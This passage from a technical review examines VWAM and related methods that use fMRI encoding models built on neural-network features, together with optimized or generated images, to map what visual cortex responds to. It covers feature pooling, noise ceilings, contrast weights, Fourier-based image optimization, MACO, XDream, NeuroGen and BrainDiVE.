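| 50,000 | 0.3713 | 0.3681 | 1.8× |
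| 25,000 | 0.3744 | 0.3719 | 4× |
| 10,000 | 0.3738 | 0.3585 | 16× |
| 2,500 | 0.3597 | 0.3519 | 64× |

Every reduced version predicted better than the full set. Shinkle attributes this to less overfitting, and the average-pooling column supports that explanation. An average is a weighted sum, so a regression on the full set could reproduce any average-pooled model by giving equal weights to all the positions in a cell. The full set must therefore predict worse because 2,880 samples are too few to estimate its weights well.

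A dog's ear that appears slightly to the left of where it appeared in the training film activates different units in the full set, so the regression must learn a separate weight for each position. After pooling, both positions usually fall in the same cell and share a weight. The model loses some precision about position but has more examples per weight. At the 2,500 limit, the loss of precision begins to lower accuracy, though it is still well above that of the full set.

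Max pooling did slightly better than averaging at every limit. It preserves the activation of a single strongly active unit in a cell, which averaging dilutes when the neighbouring units are inactive.

Shinkle defines prediction accuracy as a correlation but in one passage calls 0.3744 an R², the proportion of variance explained. If 0.3744 is a correlation, the model explains about 14% of the variance in the responses, though much of the total variance is noise that no model could predict.

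The table also probably describes a single layer. The 21 layers together hold about 7 million activations, so a limit of 50,000 per layer would cut the total at least sevenfold, but the reported reduction is only 1.8 times. The whole column fits the layer with 1,280 channels on an 8 by 8 grid. The rule reduces that grid to 6 by 6, 4 by 4, 2 by 2 and 1 by 1, leaving 1.8, 4, 16 and 64 times fewer features. Shinkle adopted a limit of 5,000, which is not in the table but would leave this layer with a 1 by 1 grid, as 2,500 does. If the table does describe this layer, the adopted limit lowers accuracy by about 0.015 and removes all information about position from the layer, but makes the model much smaller. Comparing the limits with all 21 layers in one regression would require a separate test.

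### Reducing layers that have no grid

Pooling over positions cannot shrink a fully connected layer, because each unit takes input from the whole previous layer and so has no position in the image. Researchers usually reduce such a layer with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the few directions along which data vary most. They normally apply PCA to the layer's activations for a set of images, so the result depends on the images. Shinkle instead applied it to the layer's weights, which requires no images and always gives the same components for a given network.

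The comparison used Inception V3's 1,000 pre-softmax class scores, reduced to 100 numbers. Reconstruction accuracy is the correlation between the original scores and the scores a regression predicted from those 100 numbers.

| Method | Reconstruction accuracy | Accuracy for brain responses |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 scores | 1.0000 | 0.3191 |
| PCA on activations | 0.8746 | 0.2931 |
| PCA on weights | 0.8585 | 0.3008 |
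| Averaging neighbouring units | 0.7849 | 0.2796 |
| Random projection | 0.7642 | 0.2825 |

PCA on activations preserved more of the scores, as it is designed to do, but PCA on weights predicted the brain slightly better. Shinkle takes this as evidence that a layer's weights encode which features matter. The evidence is weak because the advantage is only 0.0077, averaged over five people and measured on one layer. Even a random projection kept 89% of the full accuracy. Unlike pooling, every method here did worse than no reduction. A layer with 1,000 features is already small enough for ridge regression and well below the limit of 5,000.

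### How much of the response is predictable

A BOLD response includes noise from the scanner, breathing, small head movements and drifting attention. A model given only the picture cannot predict this noise, so researchers estimate how much of each voxel's response is repeatable. The film dataset allows this because participants saw the test clips ten times. Gallant Lab calculates a voxel's explainable variance by estimating the variance that differs between repeats and subtracting it from the total variance. Many voxels have values near zero, and some in visual cortex reach about 0.7.

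The repeatable part of a voxel's response sets its noise ceiling, the best accuracy that any model could achieve for that voxel. Shinkle and Lescroart estimate it by correlating every pair of repeats and averaging. They keep voxels whose ceiling is above zero at p < 0.05, without correcting for the number of voxels tested. This test is lenient. In the tutorial, one participant has about 70,000 voxels, so around 3,500 would pass by chance even if none responded to the films. The noise ceiling also helps in interpreting low scores. A common correction divides the model's correlation by the highest correlation possible given the noise, so a score of 0.4 becomes 0.8 if the limit is 0.5.

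After correcting for noise, Shinkle and Lescroart found that prediction accuracy was high in V1, V2 and V3, in the face areas OFA and FFA, and in the body area EBA. It was slightly lower in the scene areas OPA, PPA and RSC. One model can therefore predict responses in both early and later visual areas. It also predicted well in many voxels outside any named area, which is necessary for using VWAM to explore unlabelled regions.

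The test clips, however, came from the same collection as the training clips and shared its regularities. Gallant Lab gives the example of films in which faces always appear in the same part of the screen. Features that represent only movement and position could then predict a face area's response. In the tutorial's analysis, such features did predict responses in many areas that also respond to object categories.

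### Running localizers on the model

A localizer separates things that appear together in films, because the experimenter controls what differs between the pictures. Shinkle ran the standard localizer stimuli through the fitted model to simulate a response for every voxel. Shinkle then analysed the simulated responses exactly like real scanner data and compared them with the same participants' real responses.

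The stimuli for retinotopy (the mapping of the visual field onto the cortex) were wedges and rings like those Horikawa and Kamitani used, plus moving bars. In the participant whose maps Shinkle shows, simulated responses gave a clear map of preferred angles, with distinct boundaries between V1, V2 and V3. The early layers evidently kept enough information about position despite the pooling, and the regression recovered it from films not designed for mapping.

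The category localizer compared still pictures of faces, bodies and scenes with pictures of objects. The simulated maps again resembled the measured ones, with responses to each category in the expected areas.

The motion localizer compared moving dots with still ones. In real scans, hMT+ responded more strongly to motion, as expected, but the responses simulated with Inception V3 didn't show this difference. Inception V3 processes one frame at a time, and a frame of moving dots looks much like a frame of still dots. Averaging over 2 seconds removes the order of the frames, so the features don't distinguish motion from stillness. When Shinkle replaced Inception V3 with VideoMAE, a network trained to reconstruct video, the simulated hMT+ responses were stronger for motion.

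Despite this failure, such a model can still predict responses to films in the motion area hMT+, because films tend to show movement together with people, animals and vehicles, all of which Inception V3 can represent. If we used the Inception V3 model to optimize an image for hMT+, the image would show what tends to move in films. Someone who saw only that image could easily conclude that hMT+ prefers those objects.

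It is harder to judge how much the successes add to the case for whole-network features because, as Shinkle notes, Eickenberg and colleagues had already recovered retinotopic maps and the contrast between faces and places in 2017 with models that each used a single layer. The dissertation adds evidence that one model combining all the layers can recover both, and that the choice of network determines whether motion appears. The maps are also compared by eye, which can confirm that a region is in the right place but not that its responses are the right size.

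Simulated data can also produce spurious correlations. Shinkle found them in early visual areas after fitting a second encoding model, based only on information about bodies, to the simulated responses. To avoid them, the dissertation introduces compositional feature mapping, a procedure that aims to separate genuine selectivity from biases of the simulation. With this procedure, the body model predicted well in body-selective regions without the spurious correlations in early areas.

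### Images unlike the training films

Localizer pictures are simpler than films, but they show faces, bodies and scenes, which also appear in films. In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) tested an encoding model on computer-drawn charts, which are more artificial. They used TRIBE v2, the model Bladon and Bent used to make preferred images. It differs greatly from VWAM's encoder because it was trained on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people exposed to video, speech and text.

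The human results came from a 2018 study by Walden and colleagues, who scanned 20 people as they answered questions about two kinds of chart. A bubble chart shows each observation as a separate dot, and a surface chart shows the data as a continuous three-dimensional landscape. The team reported clusters of voxels that responded more to one kind than the other. Nasirzadeh Orang and While turned the original charts into silent three-second videos, with 60 matched pairs in colour and 60 in greyscale. For each pair, they subtracted the predicted response to the bubble chart from the predicted response to the surface chart, then checked whether the average difference had the same sign as in the human data.

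The model predicted the direction of the difference seen in people in 7 of 9 clusters for the colour charts and 4 of 5 for the greyscale ones. At least 11 of 14 would match by chance only about 3% of the time if the clusters were independent, but neighbouring clusters are not, so the real probability is higher. In four of the eleven matches, the predicted difference was smaller than 0.02, whereas predictions for an ordinary video clip ranged from about −0.35 to 0.54. The clearest agreement was in visual areas. Frontal areas gave some of the smallest differences, perhaps because the model received no question to answer. In the left superior parietal lobule, the model predicted a stronger response to surface charts, whereas people had shown the opposite. The missing question explains this mismatch less easily, because the region is associated with spatial vision.

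Nasirzadeh Orang and While compared only the direction of each effect, because the model gives one prediction for an average brain and so lacks the variation between people needed to calculate comparable statistics. An encoder can predict the direction of an effect correctly and still be badly wrong about its size. Size matters for VWAM because the optimization keeps changing the image as long as the predicted response rises.

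The charts also differ from optimized images in that nobody chose them to produce a high prediction, so the model's errors on them could fall in either direction. An optimizer searches for the image with the highest prediction, so it tends to select images whose responses the model overestimates. If two images would both produce a true response of 1.0, but the model predicts 0.9 for one and 1.4 for the other, the optimizer will choose the second, where the model's error is larger. An encoder's average accuracy on films, localizers or charts can therefore overstate its accuracy on the images that VWAM produces, even if those images resemble things for which the encoder predicts responses accurately.

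## Turning the weights into an image

Once the regression has given each voxel a weight vector, Shinkle and Lescroart compare the target's weights with those of other voxels or regions before looking for an image. They do this, rather than simply looking for the image with the highest predicted response, so that the image shows what is distinctive about the target.

### Contrast weights

For a region, they average the weight vectors of its voxels. The model is linear, so this average vector predicts the region's average response. Write β for the result, or for the weight vector of a single voxel. The program converts β to z-scores,

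z = (β − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean of the roughly 78,000 weights and σ is their standard deviation. It then subtracts z̄, the average z-scored vector of a comparison set, and divides by the length of what remains:

c = z − z̄, w = c / |c|.

The target is the dot product s(x) = w · f(x). For a single voxel, the comparison set is all cortical voxels. For a region, it is the five regions V3, LO, FFA, EBA and RSC.

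Suppose there are only two regions, A and B, and four features.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights, A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Fitted weights, B | 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Z-scores, A | −1.414 | 0 | 1.414 | 0 |
| Z-scores, B | −1.414 | 0 | 0 | 1.414 |
| Average z-score | −1.414 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Contrast weights, A | 0 | 0 | 0.707 | −0.707 |

A's weights have mean 3 and standard deviation 1.414, and B's have mean 6 and standard deviation 2.828. The contrast weights for A already have length 1, so the final division leaves them unchanged.

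The image no longer reflects what the two regions share. Feature 2 raises the predicted response of both, but its z-score is the same in both, so there is no benefit to including it in an image for A. This is useful if most of visual cortex responds to contrast and we want to know what else a face area responds to, but it means the image doesn't show everything that drives the region.

Feature 4 is a bigger problem. Its fitted weight for A is 3, so adding it to an image raises A's predicted response, but its contrast weight is negative because B responds to it more. For an image with features (0, 0, 1, 0), the encoding model predicts a response of 5 from A, and s is 0.707. For an image with features (0, 0, 1, 1), the predicted response rises to 8, but s falls to 0. The optimization would therefore select the first image, even though A is predicted to respond more to the second.

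The image for A may therefore partly reflect what B prefers. If an image for the scene area RSC contains no people, RSC may be indifferent to people, or FFA and EBA may respond to them more. Replacing EBA with another region in the comparison set could change RSC's image even if the RSC data stayed the same. With only two regions, the contrast weights are exact opposites, so the image for one region also minimizes the other's target.

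Converting to z-scores has a further effect, which appears if we write out the score before the subtraction of z̄:

z · f = (β · f − μ Σf) / σ.

The first term is the predicted response. The second subtracts the mean weight, μ, times the sum of all the features. Inception V3 sets negative activations to zero in nearly all the sampled layers, so this sum is close to the total activation. Centring the weights therefore penalizes total activation when μ is positive and rewards it when μ is negative. In the example, μ is 3 for A, so centring cancels the gain of 3 from feature 4 even before B is taken into account.

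The contrast weights also sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every feature leaves s unchanged. But doubling every feature still doubles s, so the plain dot product's bias towards strong features remains.

The penalty also affects features that the scans gave no information about. A feature that never appeared in the films has a fitted weight of zero, and centring changes this to −μ/σ. Subtracting z̄ cancels the change only if the comparison set has the same average ratio of μ to σ. The remainder is probably tiny for any one feature, since weights of both signs should leave μ near zero, but it could add up across 78,000 features.

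Shinkle and Lescroart convert the weights to z-scores because their size depends partly on the strength of the fMRI signal. Ridge regression shrinks the weights of a noisy voxel, and dividing by σ enlarges them again. A poorly predicted voxel therefore gets a target as large as that of a well-predicted one, and may yield an equally vivid image. Shinkle's dissertation lists an additional step, scaling the weights by predictive accuracy. The z-scoring that follows would cancel this scaling for a single voxel, so the step can matter only when several voxels are averaged, where it would give the reliable ones more influence.

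### The optimization loop

The program stores the image as Fourier coefficients and adjusts those instead of the pixels. The coefficients describe the image as a sum of waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves produce broad patches of shade, and high-frequency waves produce fine detail. Each coefficient is a complex number that encodes a wave's strength (its magnitude) and the position of its bright crests (its phase).

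For a region, the program runs through these steps:

1. It starts from uniform grey with a pixel value of 140, slightly lighter than the middle of the usual 0 to 255 scale. (The supplement gives this value, whereas the main text describes a start from random noise.)
2. It applies an inverse Fourier transform to turn the coefficients into pixels. The results are complex numbers, so it takes the magnitude of each one, which also ensures that no pixel is darker than black.
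3. It pads the image by 5 pixels and crops it at a random position to 500 by 500, rotates it by a random angle of up to 5 degrees either way, rescales it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05, and makes another random crop with 3 pixels of padding.
4. It extracts the features of the result in the same way as for a film frame and calculates s.
5. It computes the gradient of s all the way back to the Fourier coefficients, which is possible because every operation in between is differentiable.
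6. It changes the coefficients with Adam, a standard optimization algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.01, and returns to step 2.

After 2,500 iterations, the current image is the result.

Adam keeps two running averages for each coefficient, m for its gradient and v for the square of its gradient. The step is approximately

η · m / √v,

where η is the learning rate. If the gradient is 2 at every iteration, m and √v are both 2, so the step is η. A gradient of 200 would give the same step. If the gradient alternates between 2 and −2, m is close to zero and the coefficient hardly moves.

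Adam therefore corrects for the overall size of the target. Dividing the contrast weights by their length would matter a lot with plain gradient steps, but with Adam it mainly puts the scores of different voxels on a common scale.

### What goes wrong without constraints

If we drop the Fourier coefficients and the random changes and follow the gradient in pixels, the score rises quickly but the image becomes meaningless to a viewer. *Feature Visualization* describes the result as a kind of optical illusion for the network, full of noise and high-frequency patterns even when the step size is well chosen. A long run also reveals some of what the unit really detects, but the noise still dominates.

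Changes too small to see can have a large effect on the target because they add up across the image. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. Suppose the target's gradient has size g for each of them. Changing one value from black to white changes the target by about g. Moving every value by 1% of that range, in whichever direction increases the target, raises it by about 2,682g.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* describes such images as far from anything in the natural world. It also cites earlier evidence that networks use high-frequency detail, unrecognizable to people, to classify images correctly. If so, the noise partly reflects what the network responds to, and an image prior that removes it makes the network look more human than it is. Removing the noise is easier to defend for VWAM, because the network only stands in for the brain. Film clips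 are also unlikely to contain such patterns, so the data used to fit the regression held little evidence about how voxels respond to them.

The random changes in step 3 weaken fine patterns, which must line up exactly with the network's grid of units to have their full effect. If stripes repeat every 2 pixels, moving them by one pixel swaps bright and dark, which reverses their effect on a unit that responds to that alignment. If the first crop shifts the image by a whole number of pixels from −5 to 5, each equally likely, and the unit responds linearly, the average effect is 9% of its original size for these stripes and 92% for a wave that repeats every 50 pixels.

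Large shifts would remove more noise, but they would also blur the location of the content, which matters for voxels in early visual areas. VWAM's shifts are small enough to avoid this, because they are smaller than the 1.7-degree cells of the finest pooling grid. At the scale of the training films, one degree of the visual field corresponds to 25 pixels of the optimized image. The two crops together shift the image by at most 8 pixels, or 0.3 degrees, and a rotation of 5 degrees moves the middle of an edge by about 22 pixels, or 0.9 degrees.

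### What the Fourier coefficients contribute

With plain gradient steps, changing the Fourier coefficients changes the image in almost the same way as changing the pixels, because the transform only describes the same image along different axes. The Fourier form therefore doesn't favour smooth patterns or avoid high-frequency artifacts on its own, although Shinkle and Lescroart credit it with both.

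The recipe in *Feature Visualization* gets its effect by also scaling the frequencies. It multiplies each coefficient zₖ by a number bₖ that is larger for low frequencies. If gₖ is the gradient for the wave itself, the gradient for zₖ is bₖgₖ. A step along it, multiplied by bₖ again on the way back to the image, changes the wave by

ε · bₖ² · gₖ.

If bₖ is 1 divided by the frequency, a wave with 10 cycles across the image changes 100 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle, given the same gradient. With Adam, it changes only 10 times more slowly, because Adam's steps are about the same size for every coefficient with a steady gradient. This ratio of 10 matches photographs, in which a wave's magnitude is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency.

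The published description of VWAM doesn't mention such scaling, so anyone rebuilding the method should check the code that Shinkle and Lescroart released. Even without scaling, Adam and the random shifts should suppress fine detail. The shifts keep reversing the gradient for a high-frequency wave's coefficient, so Adam changes that coefficient in small steps. If the optimizer worked on pixels instead, each value would mix all the frequencies, and Adam couldn't slow the high ones separately.

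Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image at every step, would suppress noise more directly, but both methods also suppress edges, which would be a serious fault in an image for V2 or V3. Scaling the frequencies is gentler because fine detail can still build up if the gradient consistently reinforces it.

It is unclear, though, whether this scaling only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends. In *Feature Visualization*, images continued to improve as the number of steps grew exponentially, so they had not reached a maximum. But with all other constraints switched off, the scaling still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* notes more generally that changing how an image is represented can greatly change the result even when the target stays the same. A VWAM image is therefore the result of one particular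 procedure after 2,500 iterations, and another procedure could find a different image with as high a score.

### Changes for single voxels

Images for single voxels start from black with a little noise added. Shinkle and Lescroart found that this separated the emerging content more clearly from the background. The noise probably also helps because the magnitude taken in step 2 has no well-defined gradient when every pixel is zero, as in a completely black image.

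They also decorrelate the colour channels, following *Feature Visualization*. In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together. *Feature Visualization* measures the covariance matrix C of these values in the training photographs and converts three independent numbers into red, green and blue by multiplying them by a matrix L, where LLᵀ = C. If g is the gradient with respect to colour, a gradient step on the independent numbers changes the colour in proportion to Cg.

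If two colour channels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, decorrelation turns a gradient of (1, 0), which would increase only red, into a step of (1, 0.9). This step makes the pixel brighter but only slightly redder. In this example, decorrelation keeps colours close to those of photographs unless the gradient points towards an unusual colour over many steps, whereas Shinkle and Lescroart expect it to bring out distinct colour features.

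Both changes are meant to make the images easier to interpret, but Shinkle and Lescroart say that the effect of these changes on real fMRI responses still needs investigation. Comparing a voxel's image with a region's also requires care. The dark area around a bright patch may be left over from the starting image because altering it would not have increased the activation.

### Fixing the spectrum

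VWAM's recipe dates from 2017 and suits networks of that period. Fel, Boissin and colleagues showed in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) that it works badly on some later ones. They used the recipe to maximize each of the 1,000 class scores of a vision transformer, made ten images per class and averaged their spectra. The images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do, a problem they had not seen with older networks such as VGG. Adding more random changes didn't solve it.

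Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over a large set of photographs and optimizes only the phases:

φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))))].

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ the phases, F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, τ is a random change to the image, and E is the average over such changes. Fel and colleagues let the phases vary because experiments on human vision show that people recognize objects mainly from phase. An edge, for instance, appears where the crests of many waves line up. Because the magnitude of each frequency is fixed, high-frequency noise cannot build up.

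| | *Feature Visualization* | MACO | VWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program adjusts | Scaled Fourier coefficients | Phases only | Fourier coefficients |
| Random changes | Shifts of up to 16 and 8 pixels, rotation, rescaling | Crops averaging 25% of the image, added noise | Shifts of up to 5 and 3 pixels, rotation, rescaling |
| Optimizer and rate | Adam, 0.05 | NAdam, 1.0 | Adam, 0.01 |
| Steps | 2,560 | 256 | 2,500 |

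Fel and colleagues compared the methods by running the finished images through six other classifiers. A pattern that merely exploits a quirk of one network should not work on another. For images optimized on ResNetV2, VGG16 recognized the intended class in 90% of those made with MACO and 20% of those made with the 2017 recipe. For images optimized on a vision transformer, the figures were 50% and 30%.

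In an experiment with 174 people, participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and had to choose the copy that would activate a given output unit more. Those who had seen MACO images of the unit's preferences chose correctly more often than those who had seen images from the 2017 recipe. The older images gave no significant advantage over seeing no images. A recognizable image is not enough to establish that viewers understand the unit, but this experiment doesn't show that VWAM's images are uninformative, because VWAM uses a different network and target.

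Making the images look more natural lowered their class scores. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's random crops, the class score rose from 5.05 to 8.18, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7. Both changes made the images less like photographs of the class. Removing the random changes from the 2017 recipe had the same effect, raising the score from 3.22 to 12.4. A high predicted response is therefore a poor measure of how good a VWAM image is, because weakening the constraints usually increases the response.

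MACO would stop VWAM's optimization from raising the score just by making everything more vivid, because fixing the magnitudes also fixes the image's total contrast. But every image would then have the same mixture of frequencies and orientations, which would be awkward for early visual areas. The image for a voxel that prefers fine vertical lines would also contain the average amount of broad horizontal structure. VWAM would also have to drop MACO's random crops. Enlarging a crop that covers a quarter of the picture can move something from the lower left to the centre, so the image would no longer show a voxel's preferred location.

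The method also produces a map that could be more useful. It averages the gradients over the whole run to find the areas that the optimization changed most, then makes the other areas transparent. For a voxel, this map could separate relevant content from background without a black starting image. Fel and colleagues caution that realism doesn't guarantee a good explanation. If a network relies on something unnatural, an accurate image of its preferences may need an unnatural spectrum.

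### Methods from 2025

The 2017 approach remains in use. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies it to concept vectors, which are directions in a layer that represent ideas such as "boat" or "horse". It maximizes f · v / |f|, where f is the layer's activations and v is the concept vector. Like cosine similarity, this target does not depend on the overall strength of the activations. The paper keeps the random rotations, rescaling and crops because optimizing the target alone often produced high-frequency artifacts. *SALVE* also combines its penalties on pixel values with random changes to the image.

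*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) produces smooth images differently, by adding components of different resolutions, from a single colour for the whole picture up to 224 by 224 pixels. Changing the single colour affects every pixel, so its gradient is the sum of all the pixels' gradients. Fine patterns largely cancel in this sum, whereas broad ones add up and grow quickly. A tanh function then keeps the pixel values within limits. The program optimizes the image for several versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. In the example whose spectrum the paper reports, power fell with roughly the square of frequency, as it does in photographs, although the method does not fix the spectrum in advance. It would therefore leave more freedom than MACO for a voxel with an unusual preference.

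*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) constrains the network's activations instead of the spectrum. It guides the optimization towards the activation statistics that real images produce, and combines this with a measure of which activations are relevant to the target. Its supplement describes the comparison as sort matching and lists tests on five networks, including two large vision transformers. In sort matching, the program sorts the activations from the optimized image and from real images, then moves each optimized value towards the real value of equal rank. This keeps the sizes of the activations realistic without fixing where the strong ones occur. If the optimized image gives 5, 0 and 1 where a real image gives 2, 0 and 3, the 5 moves towards 3, the 1 moves towards 2 and the 0 stays.

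Applying this to VWAM, with the training films as the reference, could keep the features within the range in which the regression fitted their weights. It would also reintroduce some of the films' incidental associations, so an image for a face-selective voxel might include a body merely because faces and bodies appeared together in the films. The risk is greater with a trained image generator, which has learned what usually appears together in photographs.

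## Image generators and gradient-free search as alternatives

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture, often one that resembles a photograph. A program can look for a preferred image by searching through codes instead of pixels or Fourier coefficients, which limits the search to pictures the generator can make.

The signal that guides the search is a separate choice. VWAM follows gradients through a model fitted to earlier scans. Another method might show each candidate image to an animal and use how strongly a neuron fires to decide what to try next, which requires no model of the neuron. The two choices together determine how much new data a method needs and which mistakes it is prone to.

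### What changes when the program searches codes

Write G(z) for the picture that a generator makes from code z. If an encoding model predicts the response s to a picture, the target becomes s(G(z)), and the chain rule gives its gradient with respect to the code:

∂s/∂z = Jᵀ · ∂s/∂x.

J holds the sensitivity of each pixel to each number in the code. Multiplying by its transpose keeps only the changes the generator can make to the picture. If no small change to the code produces fine pixel noise, that noise does not affect the search, however much it would raise s.

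The same restriction can exclude the picture that activates a unit most. In the two-pixel network from earlier sections, h = 2x₁ − x₂ and a = h². If a generator can make only uniform pictures, (z, z), then h = z and a = z². A search over z from 0 to 1 ends at the white picture (1, 1), where a is 1. The pixel search ended at a white pixel beside a black one, where a is 4. Someone who saw only the generator's best picture would conclude that the unit responds to brightness, when it responds to an edge. Real generators can make far more pictures, but the search still returns the best picture within their range, and that picture doesn't show whether a better one exists outside it.

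### Evolving images from recorded responses

Unlike with an artificial network, researchers do not know all the connections behind a living neuron's response, so they cannot use backpropagation to compute its gradient. *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) describes XDream, a method that needs only the response. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues used it the same year on neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys.

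XDream makes a picture from each of a small set of codes. The experimenters show the pictures and record one score for each, such as the neuron's firing rate. A genetic algorithm then makes a new set of codes by recombining the old ones, favouring those that scored well, and adding random changes. This repeats until the scores stop rising or the recording session ends.

Random changes work much better on codes than on pixels, because codes contain fewer numbers. A random step in a space of n dimensions typically changes the response by only about 1/√n as much as an equally long step along the gradient, and it is as likely to lower the response as to raise it. This fraction is about 1/518 for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels and 1/64 for the 4,096-number codes that XDream's usual generator takes. Codes also describe larger patterns, so changing them at random alters shapes and textures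 instead of adding noise, as it does with pixels.

Xiao and Kreiman tested the method on artificial units, using only the units' activations. Each search covered 10,000 images, in 500 generations of 20. For one output unit of CaffeNet, the best evolved image reached an activation of 72.4. The highest activation for any of the 1.4 million photographs in ImageNet, a labelled collection widely used to train image classifiers, was 40.6. They repeated the test on 100 units in each of four layers in seven networks, including Inception V3, and the evolved image beat every photograph for the great majority of units. When they replaced the generator with raw pixels, the search did poorly for most layers and matched the generators only for units in an early layer, whose preferences are simple.

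The choice of random starting codes had little effect on the result. Across ten sets of codes, the final activation varied by less than 10%, and the images differed in their pixels but shared colours and shapes. In later layers, however, starting from the photographs that most activated a unit led to higher final activation. The search from random codes had therefore not found the best possible image for many of those units within 10,000 presentations, and the same would presumably be true for a highly selective neuron.

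In the monkeys, evolved images drove neurons more strongly than a large set of natural images. This is better evidence than a high prediction from an encoding model, because the search scores images by the neuron's measured response, which model error cannot inflate. Chance can still inflate a single measurement, so the highest-scoring images need to be shown again.

Gradient-free search suits electrode recordings better than fMRI. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, monkeys saw each image for 100 milliseconds, with 150-millisecond gaps between images, and each image's score was the mean firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared. At that pace, 10,000 images take about 42 minutes. With fMRI, at 3 seconds per image, they would take more than eight hours, and a single BOLD response is so noisy that most images would need repeats. Shinkle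 and Lescroart reject genetic algorithms for this reason.

The generator still matters when real responses guide the search. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically* describes two parallel searches for the same neuron. One used BigGAN, which makes pictures of objects, and the other used DeePSim, the family that includes XDream's generator. The experimenters mixed the two sets of images at random so that changes in the recording or the monkey's alertness would affect both searches alike. Any lasting difference in the responses must then come from the search spaces or the optimizers suited to them.

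XDream's generator imposes a fairly weak image prior. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, its training included reconstructing photographs from their activations in a late layer of CaffeNet. Codes far from those activations can produce mixtures of contours, spots and textures that resemble no particular object. In a test in the journal version of *XDream*, the generator approximated arbitrary target images, and the genetic algorithm could find such a target within 10,000 presentations using only a single number, the distance between the generated image and the target.

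### Searching a GAN under an fMRI model

NeuroGen, which Gu, Jamison and colleagues introduced in 2022, searches for images using predicted brain responses instead of responses measured in a scanner during the search. It connects an fMRI encoding model to BigGAN-deep, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network learns to distinguish generated pictures from photographs, while another learns to generate pictures that the first misclassifies as photographs. BigGAN-deep takes a class vector, which selects one of 1,000 ImageNet categories, and a noise vector, which determines which picture of that category appears.

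*Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, a later paper from the same group that tested such images in a scanner, describes a two-stage search. The program first generates 100 images for each category, averages the target region's predicted response to them, and keeps the best categories. It then adjusts the noise vector step by step to bring the predicted response closer to the desired one.

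This is efficient, but it limits the rest of the search to the chosen categories. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog but no category for the human face, so a search for images that activate a face area has to use categories whose photographs happen to contain faces. Averaging can also discard useful categories. If every picture in one category has a predicted response of 1.0, and another category averages 0.8 but includes a few pictures at 2.0, the first stage ranks the 1.0 category higher, and the second stage may never reach the pictures at 2.0.

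*Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* also searches BigGAN using an encoding model, but adjusts the category and noise inputs together. The search can therefore mix categories, which loosens the constraint, but the images are still constrained by the shapes and backgrounds BigGAN learned from ImageNet.

NeuroGen can also tailor images to one person's brain rather than an average brain. *Personalized visual encoding model construction with small data* connects the generator to encoders fitted to individuals. It also notes that earlier NeuroGen images had suggested preferences that were hard to see in the noisy scans. Those preferences remain predictions until someone tests them by scanning the same people again.

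### Steering a diffusion model

BrainDiVE, by Luo, Henderson and colleagues (2023), replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise from photographs. The model generates a picture by starting with pure noise and removing a little at each step. At each step, BrainDiVE also computes the gradient of a brain region's predicted response and uses it to adjust the picture to increase that response.

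A simplified formula shows how the two influences combine. Let p(x) be the probability of picture x among photographs. Removing noise moves the picture roughly along the gradient of log p(x), and the encoder adds its own gradient, so the total is

∇ log p(x) + γ · ∇s(x),

where γ sets the strength of the guidance. The process therefore favours pictures for which log p(x) + γ · s(x) is high. Suppose an ordinary photograph has log p = −10 and a predicted response of 1, while an odd-looking picture has log p = −14 and a predicted response of 3. With γ = 1 the totals are −9 and −11, so the ordinary photograph wins. With γ = 3 they are −7 and −5, and the odd picture wins. Unlike the uniform generator above, a diffusion model doesn't rule out unusual pictures completely, but it needs a larger predicted response to justify them.

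Hwang, Adeli and colleagues (2025) applied BrainDiVE well beyond visual cortex in *In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the Whole Brain*. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which holds scans of eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, and reported results for the four who finished every session. They divided the cortex into 1,000 parcels and trained an encoder in which each parcel has its own learned rule for weighting different parts of a picture. Its noise-corrected accuracy averaged about 0.45, compared with 0.35 for a linear model. But the linear model used only a single summary of each picture, so the gap is weak evidence about linear models such as VWAM's, whose features keep some information about position.

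They then chose parcels outside the known visual areas that responded reliably to pictures and that the encoder predicted relatively well, about 180 per person. For each parcel, they generated 400 images with BrainDiVE and used the encoder to rank both these and ImageNet photographs by predicted response. The top images for some parcels had surprisingly specific themes, including skateboarding and a child eating. For one parcel, the top images for all four participants showed hands using tools.

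To test these themes without a new scan, Hwang and colleagues made a single label for each parcel by averaging the CLIP embeddings (the lists of numbers CLIP uses to represent pictures) of its top 32 images. They ranked NSD photographs by similarity to the label and compared this order with the parcel's measured responses. As a baseline that requires no encoder, they made labels from the NSD photographs that had produced the strongest measured responses. They also repeated the test with labels made from other people's data. The table shows the total number of parcels across the four participants and the average correlations.

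| Source of the label | Parcels ranked better than chance, same person (of 744) | Mean rank correlation | Parcels ranked better than chance, other people's labels (of 196) | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSD photographs | 604 | 0.156 | 161 | 0.086 |
| ImageNet photographs chosen by the encoder | 586 | 0.152 | 164 | 0.094 |
| BrainDiVE images | 600 | 0.160 | 153 | 0.094 |

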